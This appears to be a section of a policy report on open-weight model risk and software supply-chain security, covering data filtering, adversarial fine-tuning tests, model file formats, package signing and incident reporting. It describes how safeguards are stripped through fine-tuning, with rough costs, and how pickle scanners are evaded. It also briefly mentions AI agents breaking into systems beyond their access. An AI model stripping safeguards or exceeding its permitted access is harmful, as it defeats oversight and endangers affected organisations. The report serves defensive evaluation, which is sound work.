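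*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and upload the result for ordinary users to run, so those users don't need the skill to remove the safeguards themselves. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. The clearest evidence of harm comes from image generation, where modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The largest language models are harder to misuse because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power, so Tse and colleagues expect mostly well-resourced attackers to misuse them.

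Developers can also damage safeguards by accident. Fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes makes a model more willing to answer harmful requests. After training its model on old letters, the insurance startup from the earlier sections should therefore retest whether the model refuses harmful requests.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues against treating the removal of safeguards as a problem only of open weights. Researchers removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service, and restricting downloads would leave that route open. This is a good reason not to assume that closed models are safe, but the two routes aren't equivalent. A company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the training data, ban the customer or shut down the service. Those checks are imperfect because attackers can disguise harmful data, but a developer has none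 of them once someone has downloaded the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of scientists, concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models.

### The argument over marginal risk

The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions that promotes open AI, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations on the first draft. NIST's list of changes doesn't credit commenters, so the group's influence is hard to judge. But the additions on open models and marginal risk are welcome to anyone who wants to publish weights.

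The basic case for judging models by marginal risk is sound. Chemistry textbooks and search engines can also help an attacker, and a developer held responsible for everything its model could explain would never release anything useful. Under this standard, the insurance startup also does not need to commission a study of biological weapons, because its model adds almost nothing to the public base model.

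It is difficult to choose what to compare a model with. Suppose each new release makes some attack 5% more likely to succeed than the previous one did. Every developer can truthfully say that its own model added little, but after ten releases the attack is 63% more likely to succeed. Tse and colleagues recognize this problem and advise developers to review periodically how much the total risk has changed. Comparing models with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available two years earlier, would also help.

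An open-weight model can also be more dangerous than a closed model with the same test score, because the closed one comes with monitoring and account bans. An attacker who would be caught using the closed model could use the open-weight one without being monitored. Tse and colleagues therefore argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

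Their own tiers don't entirely fit this argument. They recommend the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the closed frontier, standardized tests for those that match it, and lighter measures for those well below it. But whether a model can help someone build a weapon depends on its own capabilities, not on how they compare with the frontier. Because the frontier is moving quickly, a model well below it this year may be more capable than one that would have needed thorough testing last year. The framework comes from people at Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, and at Z.ai, a developer that would benefit from lighter measures for models below the frontier.

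The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) praises the draft but asks NIST to add risk thresholds. NIST lets each organization decide how much risk it will tolerate, so two groups could get identical test results and follow the same guidance, yet one could publish its model while the other kept it private. A shared threshold would reduce the temptation to adjust the standard once the model is finished.

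A threshold also needs a reliable measurement. The software industry association SIIA called the first draft an important first step. Abbate and Lekas, writing for the association, particularly welcomed its acknowledgment that some things can't yet be measured well, including how a model's test scores relate to real harm and how well its safeguards work. A precise limit on an unreliable score could stop harmless releases and allow dangerous ones. For now, the most workable threshold for a small team is probably a comparison with a named, well-studied model, revised whenever better tests become available.

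The guidance also has a gap for specialized models. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) told NIST that some AI models trained on biological data fall outside the definition of a dual-use foundation model because they may have too few parameters or too narrow a purpose. The second draft kept the definition, although NIST acknowledges that smaller, specialized models can also be misused. Academic groups often build such models, so a university lab that designs proteins could correctly conclude that the guidance doesn't cover its model, even if publishing the model would be dangerous.

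### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Because users can remove safeguards added after training, some researchers have tried to keep models from learning dangerous knowledge at all. In the most detailed test, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (fragments of words). They used unfiltered data for one model and, for the others, removed documents that might teach them about biological weapons.

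Their filter started with a list of terms taken from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. In the strict version, the researchers removed the rest. In the milder version, they did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but for the last 50 billion they used a small classifier to keep flagged documents that were probably harmless. This roughly halved the share removed at that stage, from 9.4% to 5%. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

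The researchers then tested the models on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Without a list of possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably fall.

The harder test was adversarial fine-tuning, in which an attacker trains a finished model on harmful material. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the biology text they had removed from the training data. The models showed substantial resistance throughout, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' resistance.

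Filtering failed in several other tests. A filtered model could still make good use of a passage containing the answer when the researchers supplied one, so an attacker with the right documents or a search tool could get around the filter. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no model withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. Teaching models false information about biological weapons brought no convincing improvement over filtering alone. Filtering also doesn't seem to work for general behavior that doesn't depend on a small set of facts, such as producing insults or complying with harmful requests.

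Even the main result is less reassuring when measured in dollars instead of training steps. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $100 at an assumed $3 an hour per processor. That would deter hardly anyone. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that finding good training data may be the real obstacle. The dataset and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to create, and a collection of dangerous instructions could be even harder to assemble. The researchers didn't measure how much this would slow an attacker.

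The models were also weaker than other open models of their size, and answering exam questions is very different from making a weapon. Casper and colleagues report that another team found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, perhaps because the results depend heavily on the details of the filter. It is still unclear whether filtering could work against cyberattacks, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. This is a serious limitation because much of the concern about open-weight models is about cyberattacks.

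The filtering itself took a day and a half on 80 processors, or roughly $9,000 at the same assumed price, which a university could afford. The more basic problem for small teams is that filtering works only for a team that trains a model from scratch. The chemistry group can choose a base model whose developer filtered the data, and can avoid adding dangerous material during its own training, but it can't remove what the base model has already learned.

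### Safeguards added after training

Most research on safeguards for finished models tries to make the models resist tampering, so that removing their safeguards would take something closer to full retraining. The inventors of these defenses often report that they survive thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. Casper and colleagues report that the best defenses last only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. Tse and colleagues cite attacks that broke leading methods by fine-tuning a model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Methods that resist attacks longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

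A small team should therefore be skeptical of a defense that only its inventors have tested. It can still add refusal training, which takes few resources and stops people who won't bother to modify the model. But when it decides whether to publish the weights, it should assume that a determined user will get past the refusals.

Few developers report testing their models after adversarial fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten of the most downloaded language models released in 2025. The documentation for six mentioned removing unsafe data, often in just a few sentences. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss had published tests after adversarial fine-tuning, and none of the documentation mentioned training to resist tampering or releasing the model in stages for safety. The developers may have done more than they reported, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety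 Research Priorities* (2026) also describes testing under malicious fine-tuning as uncommon, so a university group has no common practice to look up.

### Releasing in stages and documenting the limits

A staged release delays the moment when the developer loses control of the model. The developer might first give the model to a few trusted testers, then offer it as an online service, and publish the weights last. NIST suggests using the earlier stages to learn how people use the model and to give security professionals time to fix flaws that the model could help attackers exploit.

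Z.ai took this approach with GLM-5.3, according to Tse and colleagues. Selected security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then gave more people access, and published the full weights after completing its safety evaluations. This account comes partly from the company, and it omits what the partners found and whether Z.ai changed anything as a result. If a developer isn't prepared to stop a staged release, the staging mostly just delays it, though the delay gives defenders some time.

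A small group can do a modest version of this. The chemistry group could invite ten researchers to use its model through a password-protected website for a month and read the logs with their permission. The group would learn about honest mistakes and unexpected uses, but much less about attackers, who are unlikely to seek access this way.

If the group does publish, it can document what it tested, what it didn't, and which safeguards a user can remove. It should also tell other developers what they need to add, such as a filter if they offer the model to the public. This documentation takes little work and may keep a startup from assuming that the model will still refuse dangerous requests after further training. A contact address is also useful. The group can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, but it can warn users, correct the next version, and ask hosting sites to remove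 altered copies intended for misuse.

Tracing those copies is harder. Developers can hide an identifying signal, or watermark, in a model. But Casper and colleagues report that common changes, such as fine-tuning the model or compressing its weights, can make current watermarks undetectable. A small team would do better to spend its time on testing than on watermarking.

### Evaluations a small team can run

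NIST describes many ways to test for chemical and biological misuse, and their costs vary enormously. The last column below is a judgment about which are realistic for a group of about five people with no security specialists.

| Evaluation | What it involves | Can a small team do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public question sets | Hundreds or thousands of questions with automatic scoring | Yes |
| Comparison with a better-known model | The same tests on both models | Yes |
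| Adversarial fine-tuning | Training the model on sensitive material and testing it again | Yes, with public research data |
| Expert assessment | Chemists or virologists question the model and judge its answers | Only with outside experts |
| Uplift study | Comparing people who use the model with people who don't | Rarely, because it needs many participants |
| Laboratory study | Carrying out safe versions of dangerous procedures | No, except with a specialist laboratory |
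| Tests based on secret information about attackers | Government knowledge of groups and methods | Only with government help |

Simple tests are most useful when a model does badly. A model that can't answer basic questions about laboratory work probably can't guide a beginner through making a weapon. A high score is harder to interpret, because a model may answer factual questions correctly and still give poor practical help. NIST also warns that the best models already match human experts on many simple tests, which makes these tests less and less useful for showing that a model is safe.

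Public question sets also have flaws. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on a popular four-choice test of biological knowledge, where random guessing should score 25%. They removed questions that models could answer from the answer choices alone. A small team should use a corrected set like theirs, because an uncorrected one may measure skill at multiple-choice tests instead of biological knowledge.

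NIST recommends comparing a model with a better-known one, especially for organizations with limited resources. In its hypothetical example, laboratory tests have shown that model A gives real help in making a virus, and a developer might consider model B's risk manageable because B does much worse on related questions. This is slightly puzzling, because model B could be less helpful than model A and still be dangerous. The comparison is more convincing if specialists have tested model A and found that it gives little help.

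The chemistry group should test its model against the public base model, first as they are and then after fine-tuning both on the same sensitive material, since an attacker could fine-tune either one. If the chemistry model does no better than the base model after fine-tuning, publishing it probably adds little risk. If it does much better, the group's training has made an attacker's work easier, and the group needs expert advice before it releases the weights.

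This is affordable. Scaling up the attack in *Deep Ignorance* to 30 billion parameters would take about 150 processor-hours per model, or roughly $900 for both at $3 an hour. The main expense is perhaps two or three weeks of a skilled person's time. The group should try several training settings, because an attack that fails with one may succeed with another, and a failed attack never proves that a better one won't work. It must also keep the deliberately weakened copies private and delete them afterwards, since they are what it doesn't want to publish.

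Beyond this point the group needs outside experts and study participants. NIST recommends experts who know both the science and the security problem. A university can probably find a chemist more easily than someone who knows how terrorist groups have tried to obtain chemicals. An uplift study needs enough participants to detect a worrying effect, including among the few who do unusually well with the model's help.

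Some of the information developers need is available only from governments. NIST expects agencies to supply threat profiles and knowledge of past incidents, and to assess the most sensitive risks in classified settings. It also advises developers to consult the government about sensitive findings before making them public. A large laboratory with contacts at the relevant agencies may be able to do this with a phone call, but a university group that gets a worrying result a week before its planned release may not know whom to call. Its safest choice is to postpone publishing the weights until it knows whom to consult.

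## Security practices built into open-source platforms and tools

Published guidance helps a team only if someone reads it and finds time to act on it. A platform that many projects share can remove most of that work. Hugging Face hosts models, and GitHub stores source code and runs the automated workflows that turn it into releases. Package registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, distribute the finished software. When one of these platforms changes what it does automatically, the change reaches even developers who have never read a NIST document.

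A recommendation usually becomes a default in stages. Someone writes a tool that makes the practice easy. The platform offers the tool as an option, then turns it on for new projects, and sometimes later rejects releases that don't comply. PyPI skipped the earlier stages and moved directly to rejecting archives that different installers would unpack differently, after it learned that attackers could build them. This rule required little work from maintainers because no legitimate project needs such an archive, but changing how people save, sign or publish their work is harder.

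### Safer model files

Python developers have long saved models with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. Loading a pickle file runs instructions that rebuild the model, and those instructions can call almost any Python function. An attacker can add instructions that delete files or send passwords to another machine, and they will run as soon as someone loads the model.

Hugging Face released a replacement, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file has a header that lists the name and data type of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves, and contains no instructions to run.

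Hugging Face also built a converter for older models. Anyone can enter the address of a public model, and the tool converts the file and sends the owner a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or ignore. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) examined these requests across 35,094 repositories, with data up to August 2024. Owners had merged 13.9% of the requests and left 83.5% open. The share merged rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024.

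Accepting a request takes one click, but checking that the converted model still works can take much longer. This was a key concern in the few requests that drew real discussion, and some owners reported corrupted files or worse results. Conversion also didn't remove the danger, because 98.7% of the older repositories that adopted safetensors kept the old file next to the new one. In February 2024, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could hijack the converter itself, because it opened untrusted models with the unsafe loading method it was meant to replace.

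New projects have moved away from pickle files much more than old ones. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained pickle files in March 2025. *DITTO* (2026) applied a similar popularity threshold but counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle files in 9.3% of them. Because the earlier figure includes old repositories, the difference doesn't show that pickle use fell by four-fifths in a year. It is consistent with new projects following the default format while few people convert old ones. By April 2026, safetensors was the default format for distributing models on the Hub, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026).

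Hugging Face runs several scanners on the remaining pickle files, as *PickleFuzzer* (2026) describes. A scanner compares the functions a file calls with a list of dangerous ones, so an attacker can get past it by reaching a dangerous function indirectly. Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners. Scanners also raise many vague warnings. Hugging Face had labeled 8,859 of the files that *DITTO* examined, marking 5,840 as safe, 21 as unsafe and 2,998, about a third, with "caution." Users who see the warning that often will probably learn to click through it.

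By contrast, the default loader in PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, now permits only a short list of functions known to be safe. This is stronger protection, but it also blocks some harmless models. In a sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 15.4% had at least one model that the loader would refuse. Some library maintainers have responded to complaints by switching the protection off for all their users. Kellas and colleagues built an alternative that uses each library's source code to create a separate list of permitted functions. In their tests, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded about 80% of the harmless ones, but some people would still be tempted to disable it if it were the default.

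Known malicious files are rare. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) reports 23 among 77,974 models from repositories last updated in 2025 (about one in 3,400), though this counts only files its own tool caught. The average download is probably harmless, but an attacker doesn't need many files if one of them has a name similar to a popular model's.

Safetensors protects only the file of weights. Many models also come with Python code that a user has to run to load them, and safetensors does not make that code safe. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) examines the risk of running such code. The format also does not detect a model that someone has trained to misbehave. The insurance startup should choose a model in safetensors and leave the option to run the publisher's code switched off unless an engineer has read that code.

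### Signing models and packages

Comparing a file's hash with the published one catches damage in transit, but an intruder who takes over the download page can replace both the file and the hash. A digital signature links the hash to its publisher. The publisher's software computes the hash and signs it with a private key. The user's software then recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key.

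Sigstore, a free signing service, spares volunteer maintainers the burden of guarding a private key for years. Maintainers log in with an existing account, such as one on GitHub, and receive a short-lived certificate. Their software signs the release, and a public log records the signature. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), developers' decisions about signing depend heavily on how well the tools fit their usual workflow.

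The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has written a specification that applies the same method to models. The publisher's software hashes every file in the model's folder and signs the hashes together. NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalog this way, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that checking the signatures on download is still manual. NVIDIA has engineers whose job is to prepare releases, so its example is weak evidence of what a university group will do.

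A signature identifies the signer but doesn't make the file safe, since a malicious publisher can sign a malicious model. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) also points out that developers often sign only the weights and leave out the templates and configuration files that shape what the model receives and does. An attacker can alter those files without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole release and checking the signature at every use would prevent this, but this practice is rare on open model hubs.

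*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines another gap, which arises when models are compressed. Volunteers often quantize a model, storing its weights with less precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The new file has a different hash, so the original publisher's signature no longer matches it. Anyone who downloads it has to trust the volunteer as well as the original developer.

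### Signed records of how a release was built

Most users install a finished package rather than the source code that other people have reviewed. A signed build record links the package to its source code. It lists the repository the code came from, the service that built it, the instructions the service followed and the other software that went into it. The SLSA framework sorts builds into levels, from builds with a basic record to tightly isolated builds with two reviewers.

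The build service writes and signs the record, so the maintainer mostly has to set it up once. On PyPI this usually happens through Trusted Publishing. The maintainer specifies which automated workflow may release the package, and PyPI gives that workflow a short-lived credential, so the project no longer needs to store a permanent publishing token. According to PyPI's review of 2025, about 17% of that year's uploads had a signed record. This is respectable for an optional feature but far too low for an installer to reject every package that lacks one.

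A build record shows where a release came from, but not that the source code was free of malicious changes or that nobody had tampered with the build service. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) adds that neither Sigstore's log nor an SLSA record identifies the registry that supplied the file, which matters to a company that uses both private and public registries.

### The Ultralytics compromise

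In December 2024, attackers inserted cryptocurrency-mining software into four releases of Ultralytics, a popular Python package for recognizing objects in images. Users noticed and warned one another on GitHub, according to TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack*. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the malicious releases were available for more than 12 hours.

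The project used Trusted Publishing, so investigators had signed records to work with. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the first malicious releases had come through the project's normal workflow, which ruled out a stolen publishing token. The malicious code was therefore either in the repository or inserted during the build. Investigators later found that the attackers had tampered with a cache of reusable files that the workflow relied on.

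The records could not prevent these releases because the approved workflow had built and published the packages, as recorded. The signature and the build record were both in order, so checking them would not have alerted users to the cryptocurrency miner.

Later malicious releases had no signed record and no matching activity in the source repository. The attackers published them with an old PyPI token that was still available to the workflow, probably left over from before the project adopted Trusted Publishing. An installer that expected a signed record from Ultralytics could have rejected these packages, but common installers did not yet check for one. Like the model owners who kept their pickle files, the project had adopted a safer system without disabling the old one.

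In response, PyPI proposed looking for tokens that go unused while a project publishes another way, since these are probably safe to revoke. It was also expanding a quarantine feature (PyPI, 2024) that makes a suspicious project hard to install while someone investigates. Quarantine can only limit the damage, though. PyPI acted quickly against the malicious LiteLLM release, but many users had already downloaded it, which is a reason to put more effort into stopping bad releases before they go out.

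### Compulsory login checks and package worms

Two-factor login requires something besides a password, such as a code from a phone or a physical security key. PyPI requires it of anyone who publishes packages. In 2023, GitHub began requiring it of people who contribute code, and the following year it reported that nearly 95% of those it had asked had enrolled. That rate is far higher than the safetensors converter's. The obvious reason is that developers could ignore a pull request but would eventually lose access to GitHub if they ignored the login rule.

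The maintainer spends a few minutes setting up two-factor authentication and must keep a way to recover the account. The platform helps people who lose their phones, which is slow because an attacker may falsely claim to have lost one. Attackers can also get maintainers to reveal codes from a phone. In September 2025, a fake npm support email tricked the maintainer of several very popular JavaScript packages into giving away his password and code. A security key would have resisted this attack because it responds only to the genuine website.

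Two-factor login protects people's accounts, but software usually publishes with a token instead of going through the login page. A worm called Shai-Hulud exploited this on npm about a week after the fake email. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the developer's machine for tokens. If it found an npm token, it published infected versions of the developer's other packages, and it spread further when people installed those. GitHub, which owns npm, removed more than 500 compromised packages. A later wave reached 834 packages, according to a notice on the website of Socket, the security company that published *PyPI on Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack* (Gooding, 2024).

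A worm keeps spreading only if each infected maintainer infects more than one other on average. If that average is 1.6 and a registry makes half of the stolen tokens useless, it falls to 0.8 and the outbreak dies out. One careful maintainer can't have this effect, because the worm continues through everyone else. After the first wave, GitHub announced shorter lifetimes for npm tokens and a move toward trusted publishing, and it later revoked npm's oldest type of permanent token. Stolen tokens remained a problem elsewhere, as in the October 2026 attack on LiteLLM.

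The table gives an assessment of what each control could do against these attacks.

| Attack | Two-factor login | Signed build record | Short-lived publishing credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed or reused password | Stops most attempts | May reveal a release made outside the usual workflow | Little effect if the account can create new tokens |
| First Ultralytics releases | No effect | Helps investigators; the record is valid | No effect, because the real workflow published |
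| Later Ultralytics releases | No effect on the old token | The missing record is a warning, if anyone checks | Would have helped if the project had revoked the old token |
| Worm using stolen npm tokens | Helps only if npm asks for it at each release | The missing record is a warning, if anyone checks | Slows the spread |

None of these controls would have stopped the first malicious Ultralytics releases. The project needed a safer workflow to prevent them, which a platform can encourage but can't easily impose. PyPI advises maintainers not to share caches between ordinary development and releases, and to specify the exact version of every tool used in a build. A free program called zizmor can find many of the risky settings, but a person must still understand and correct them.

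### What an OpenSSF Scorecard score means

OpenSSF Scorecard is a free tool designed to measure whether projects follow such advice. It inspects a public repository for a range of security practices, scores each from 0 to 10, and combines the scores into a total that gives more weight to serious risks. It checks, for example, whether a second person reviews changes, whether automated workflows have more access than they need, and whether maintainers still fix problems. A company can score every library it uses without asking the maintainers for anything.

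Scorecard can detect only practices that leave a record it can read. Two maintainers who review each other's work over a video call may get no credit for it. A lone maintainer can't earn a good score for peer review, however careful the work.

The evidence that high-scoring projects are more secure is mixed. In *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2023), Zahan, Shohan and colleagues compared the scores of npm and PyPI packages with the number of vulnerabilities outsiders had reported. Their models explained only 9% to 12% of the variation, and packages with higher total scores had more reported vulnerabilities. Popular packages probably have both better practices and more people looking for flaws, while flaws in a package that nobody inspects go unreported, so the result doesn't show that practices such as code review make software worse.

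Zahan and Williams got a more encouraging result in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (2025), which measured different outcomes in npm projects. Higher total scores were associated with about five fewer open vulnerabilities and with fixing vulnerable dependencies about seven months sooner. They also used statistical methods meant to separate cause from correlation. Such methods work only if the researchers have accounted for everything else that differs between projects, and the amount of skilled time a team has is very hard to measure from outside. A company with four paid maintainers can both review every change and repair flaws quickly. A project with one volunteer could reach the same score and still lack the time to make repairs as quickly.

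Neither study shows that raising a project's score makes it safer. An experiment could test this by offering help with particular practices to randomly chosen projects and following them for a year or two. Until someone runs one, a small team should read the individual checks and ignore the total. It is worth spending an hour on a warning that a workflow can publish releases when it only needs to run tests, but not on adding a badge or a policy file just to raise the score from 6 to 7.

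### The Open Secure AI Alliance and its SAFE proposal

There are far fewer shared practices for incidents in which an AI agent breaks into a system than for publishing files and packages. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a group of companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop open security tools. It launched on July 27 with about two dozen members and had more than 120 a week later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Members have contributed code that small teams can use, including Microsoft's PyRIT, a toolkit for testing AI systems.

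On August 4 the alliance published a draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a system for reporting incidents and near misses. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat wrote it with other members, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The draft is open for comment.

Suppose the insurance startup gives an AI agent access to one insurer's claims system, and the agent gets into another insurer's records. Under the draft, even if nobody intended this, the startup would notify the affected insurer as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. It would publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling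 customers about a credible data exposure. The startup would need records of the agent's instructions, actions and permissions, so it has to set up logging before an incident.

SAFE would look for failures that recur across companies and publish tests, detection rules and ready-made configurations that small teams could use. If a popular agent toolkit included one of those configurations, every startup using the toolkit would benefit without filing or reading a report.

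SAFE is modeled on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation, but it lacks an important incentive. US aviation regulators generally don't penalize a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation, while SAFE has no formal legal protection for companies that report. Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios that there had been very little pushback and that people wanted to share. But sending an embarrassing report to an exchange backed by a company's suppliers and competitors is harder than wanting to share, as people did in August.

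Growth in the alliance's membership doesn't show that anyone has adopted SAFE. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined in August. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments. When asked in October why OpenAI was not a member, NVIDIA's Mark Weatherford said that hundreds of companies were waiting for approval to join, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Asked separately whether the alliance was only symbolic, he said that its success depended on the participants and pointed to their number. GitLab's *Building AI security in the open* (2026), which announced that the code host had joined, doesn't mention SAFE. These statements don't show that any company has filed a report or committed to the deadlines.

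### Who controls the defaults, and who does the work

A single platform decision can protect thousands of projects, but it can also inconvenience the volunteers who maintain them and have little say in it. In 2022, PyPI announced that it would require two-factor login for its most downloaded packages. Markus Unterwaditzer, who maintained one of them in his spare time, objected that the rule used up volunteers' time to help companies meet their compliance requirements. He deleted his package and uploaded it again to remove its "critical" label. The deletion also removed older versions, which broke software that depended on them.

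He had a point that companies that pay nothing for a library get most of the protection when its maintainer uses a security key. But his own response showed how many people one account can affect, which is PyPI's best argument for the rule. PyPI reduced the cost to maintainers by offering several thousand free security keys, paid for by Google. That seems a fair exchange for a task that takes minutes, but it would not be for one that takes a weekend each month, such as reviewing every dependency by hand. For work like that, the question of paying maintainers becomes hard to avoid.

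Defaults can also favor large companies' services. Trusted Publishing works with GitHub, GitLab, Google Cloud and ActiveState, so a project that runs its own build server may have to move or go without it. PyPI still accepts ordinary tokens for this reason, but that means attackers can also use old tokens, as happened to Ultralytics. Revoking tokens that a project has stopped using is a sensible compromise because it doesn't affect independent projects.

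Hugging Face responded to a similar concern in April 2026 by transferring the safetensors trademark, repository and governance to the Linux Foundation. The project's two core maintainers still lead it day to day. The transfer makes it harder for one company to change the format for its own benefit, but it doesn't cover the Hub, where Hugging Face still decides which files to flag and how alarming the warnings look.

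The platforms' own security work also depends on outside money. Amazon Web Services sponsors PyPI's safety and security engineer. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund and Google paid for the work on signed build records. If that funding ended, the existing rules would stay in place, but fewer people would be available to investigate suspicious packages or help locked-out maintainers recover their accounts.

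## What makes small firms and volunteer projects adopt a voluntary standard

PyPI could make two-factor login compulsory because it can lock out anyone who refuses. The publisher of a voluntary standard, such as NIST with its secure development profile, has no such power over a team that ignores it, so someone on the team has to decide that the standard is worth the work.

### Fourteen interviews about uptake

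Neaher explored the decision to adopt a voluntary standard in fourteen interviews between December 2024 and March 2025. None of the interviewees faulted the technical quality of security standards for open-source software. They thought the hard part was getting people to use them, and Neaher concludes that policymakers should work on uptake instead of redesigning the standards.

All the interviewees said that volunteers are less likely to look for standards and apply them, because this is unpaid extra work that they don't enjoy. Employees of large software companies often bring their employer's practices to the open-source projects they work on. Large projects also gain more from uniform practices, since code from many contributors has to fit together.

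Many open-source developers resist anything that looks like outside control, because they value their independence and judge one another by reputation more than by job title. One interviewee suggested requiring contributors to hold a formal credential showing that they understand security. Others disliked this because it would exclude people. They much preferred badges, which show users that a project meets certain criteria but don't stop anyone from contributing. Developers could therefore welcome a government's list of controls as a mark of quality but resist the same list as an entry requirement.

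Some obstacles are practical. There is no single catalog of standards, so a hobbyist may not know which ones apply. Bringing an old project up to standard takes much longer than following the standard from the start, because someone first has to understand code that many other people wrote. Some developers who gave their own work to a standards body later found they had to pay for a license to use it.

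Neaher scored six policy ideas out of 15, based on how the community would respond, how easy the idea would be to carry out, and how much it would increase uptake. She recommends three of them:

- A federal agency should hire respected open-source developers and hold working sessions with the community (13 points).
- The government should give foundations large grants to rewrite important projects so that they meet security standards (12 points).
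- An agency should build a free, searchable database of standards (11 points).

Badges also scored 12, but she left them out because OpenSSF already awards them. Credentials scored 5.

Neaher acknowledges that the grants would probably miss individuals and small groups. Her main example is rewriting programs from C or C++ into Rust, a language that prevents many errors in how software uses memory. This could help a library like OpenSSL, but it would not have prevented the attack on LiteLLM, in which the attackers used a key that nobody had revoked.

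Fourteen interviews can show that an obstacle exists and how it works, but not how common it is. Neaher didn't pick her interviewees at random, and even in a random sample, hearing no complaints from fourteen people would be consistent with almost a fifth of all such experts having complaints. Her interviewees include developers and maintainers, but also officials, academics and an employee of a standards body, and she describes none of them as a startup founder. Much of her evidence about volunteers therefore comes from people describing someone else's behavior. Support for the database is also weak evidence. One person suggested it and the later interviewees all liked it, but they could approve of a free database without committing to anything.

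The finding about technical quality concerns open-source software in general. Interviewees might have been less satisfied with AI security standards, several of which are still drafts.

### Cyber Essentials and the firms that use it

The most useful evidence of what small firms do comes from Cyber Essentials, a British certification scheme that began in 2014 and is owned by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The scheme is not specific to AI and covers only five controls: firewalls, secure settings on computers and other devices, limits on what each user can access, malware protection, and prompt security updates.

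A firm fills in a questionnaire about these controls, a board member signs it, and an outside certification body reviews the answers. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds technical tests by an outside assessor. Certificates last a year. Prices start at £320 plus tax and rise with the size of the firm, according to Pyralink's *Cyber Essentials Plus Guide 2026*, a vendor publication. The price excludes the staff time needed to put the controls in place, which could easily cost a disorganized firm several times as much.

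The insurance startup would already meet much of Cyber Essentials if it had adopted the eight controls in the earlier example. But Cyber Essentials doesn't cover training data or the origin of a base model, and it doesn't require a firm to search its public code for leaked keys. It can therefore provide evidence about whether small firms will adopt a short, cheap standard, but much less about whether such a standard would protect an AI developer.

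Official totals make Cyber Essentials look larger than it is. The British science and technology ministry (DSIT, 2025) reported 53,699 certificates in a year, an increase of 18%. That total counts every firm with Cyber Essentials Plus twice, because a firm must get the standard certificate first. *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), by the certification company CyberSmart, counts the two certificates as one and compares the government's figures with the number of UK businesses that have employees.

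| Size of firm | Certificates, year to June 2026 | Equivalent share of firms | Share a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (250 or more employees) | 4,302 | 51.6% | 45.6% |
| Medium (50 to 249) | 9,151 | 23.8% | 20.2% |
| Small (10 to 49) | 16,237 | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| Micro (under 10) | 16,555 | 1.4% | 1.2% |

These shares may be slightly too high because one firm can hold several certificates, but they agree fairly well with survey evidence. Computer Weekly reports that 30% of businesses in a government survey of firms with at least 50 employees said they followed Cyber Essentials, up from 23% a year earlier. The certificates in the top two rows are equivalent to 29% of firms that size.

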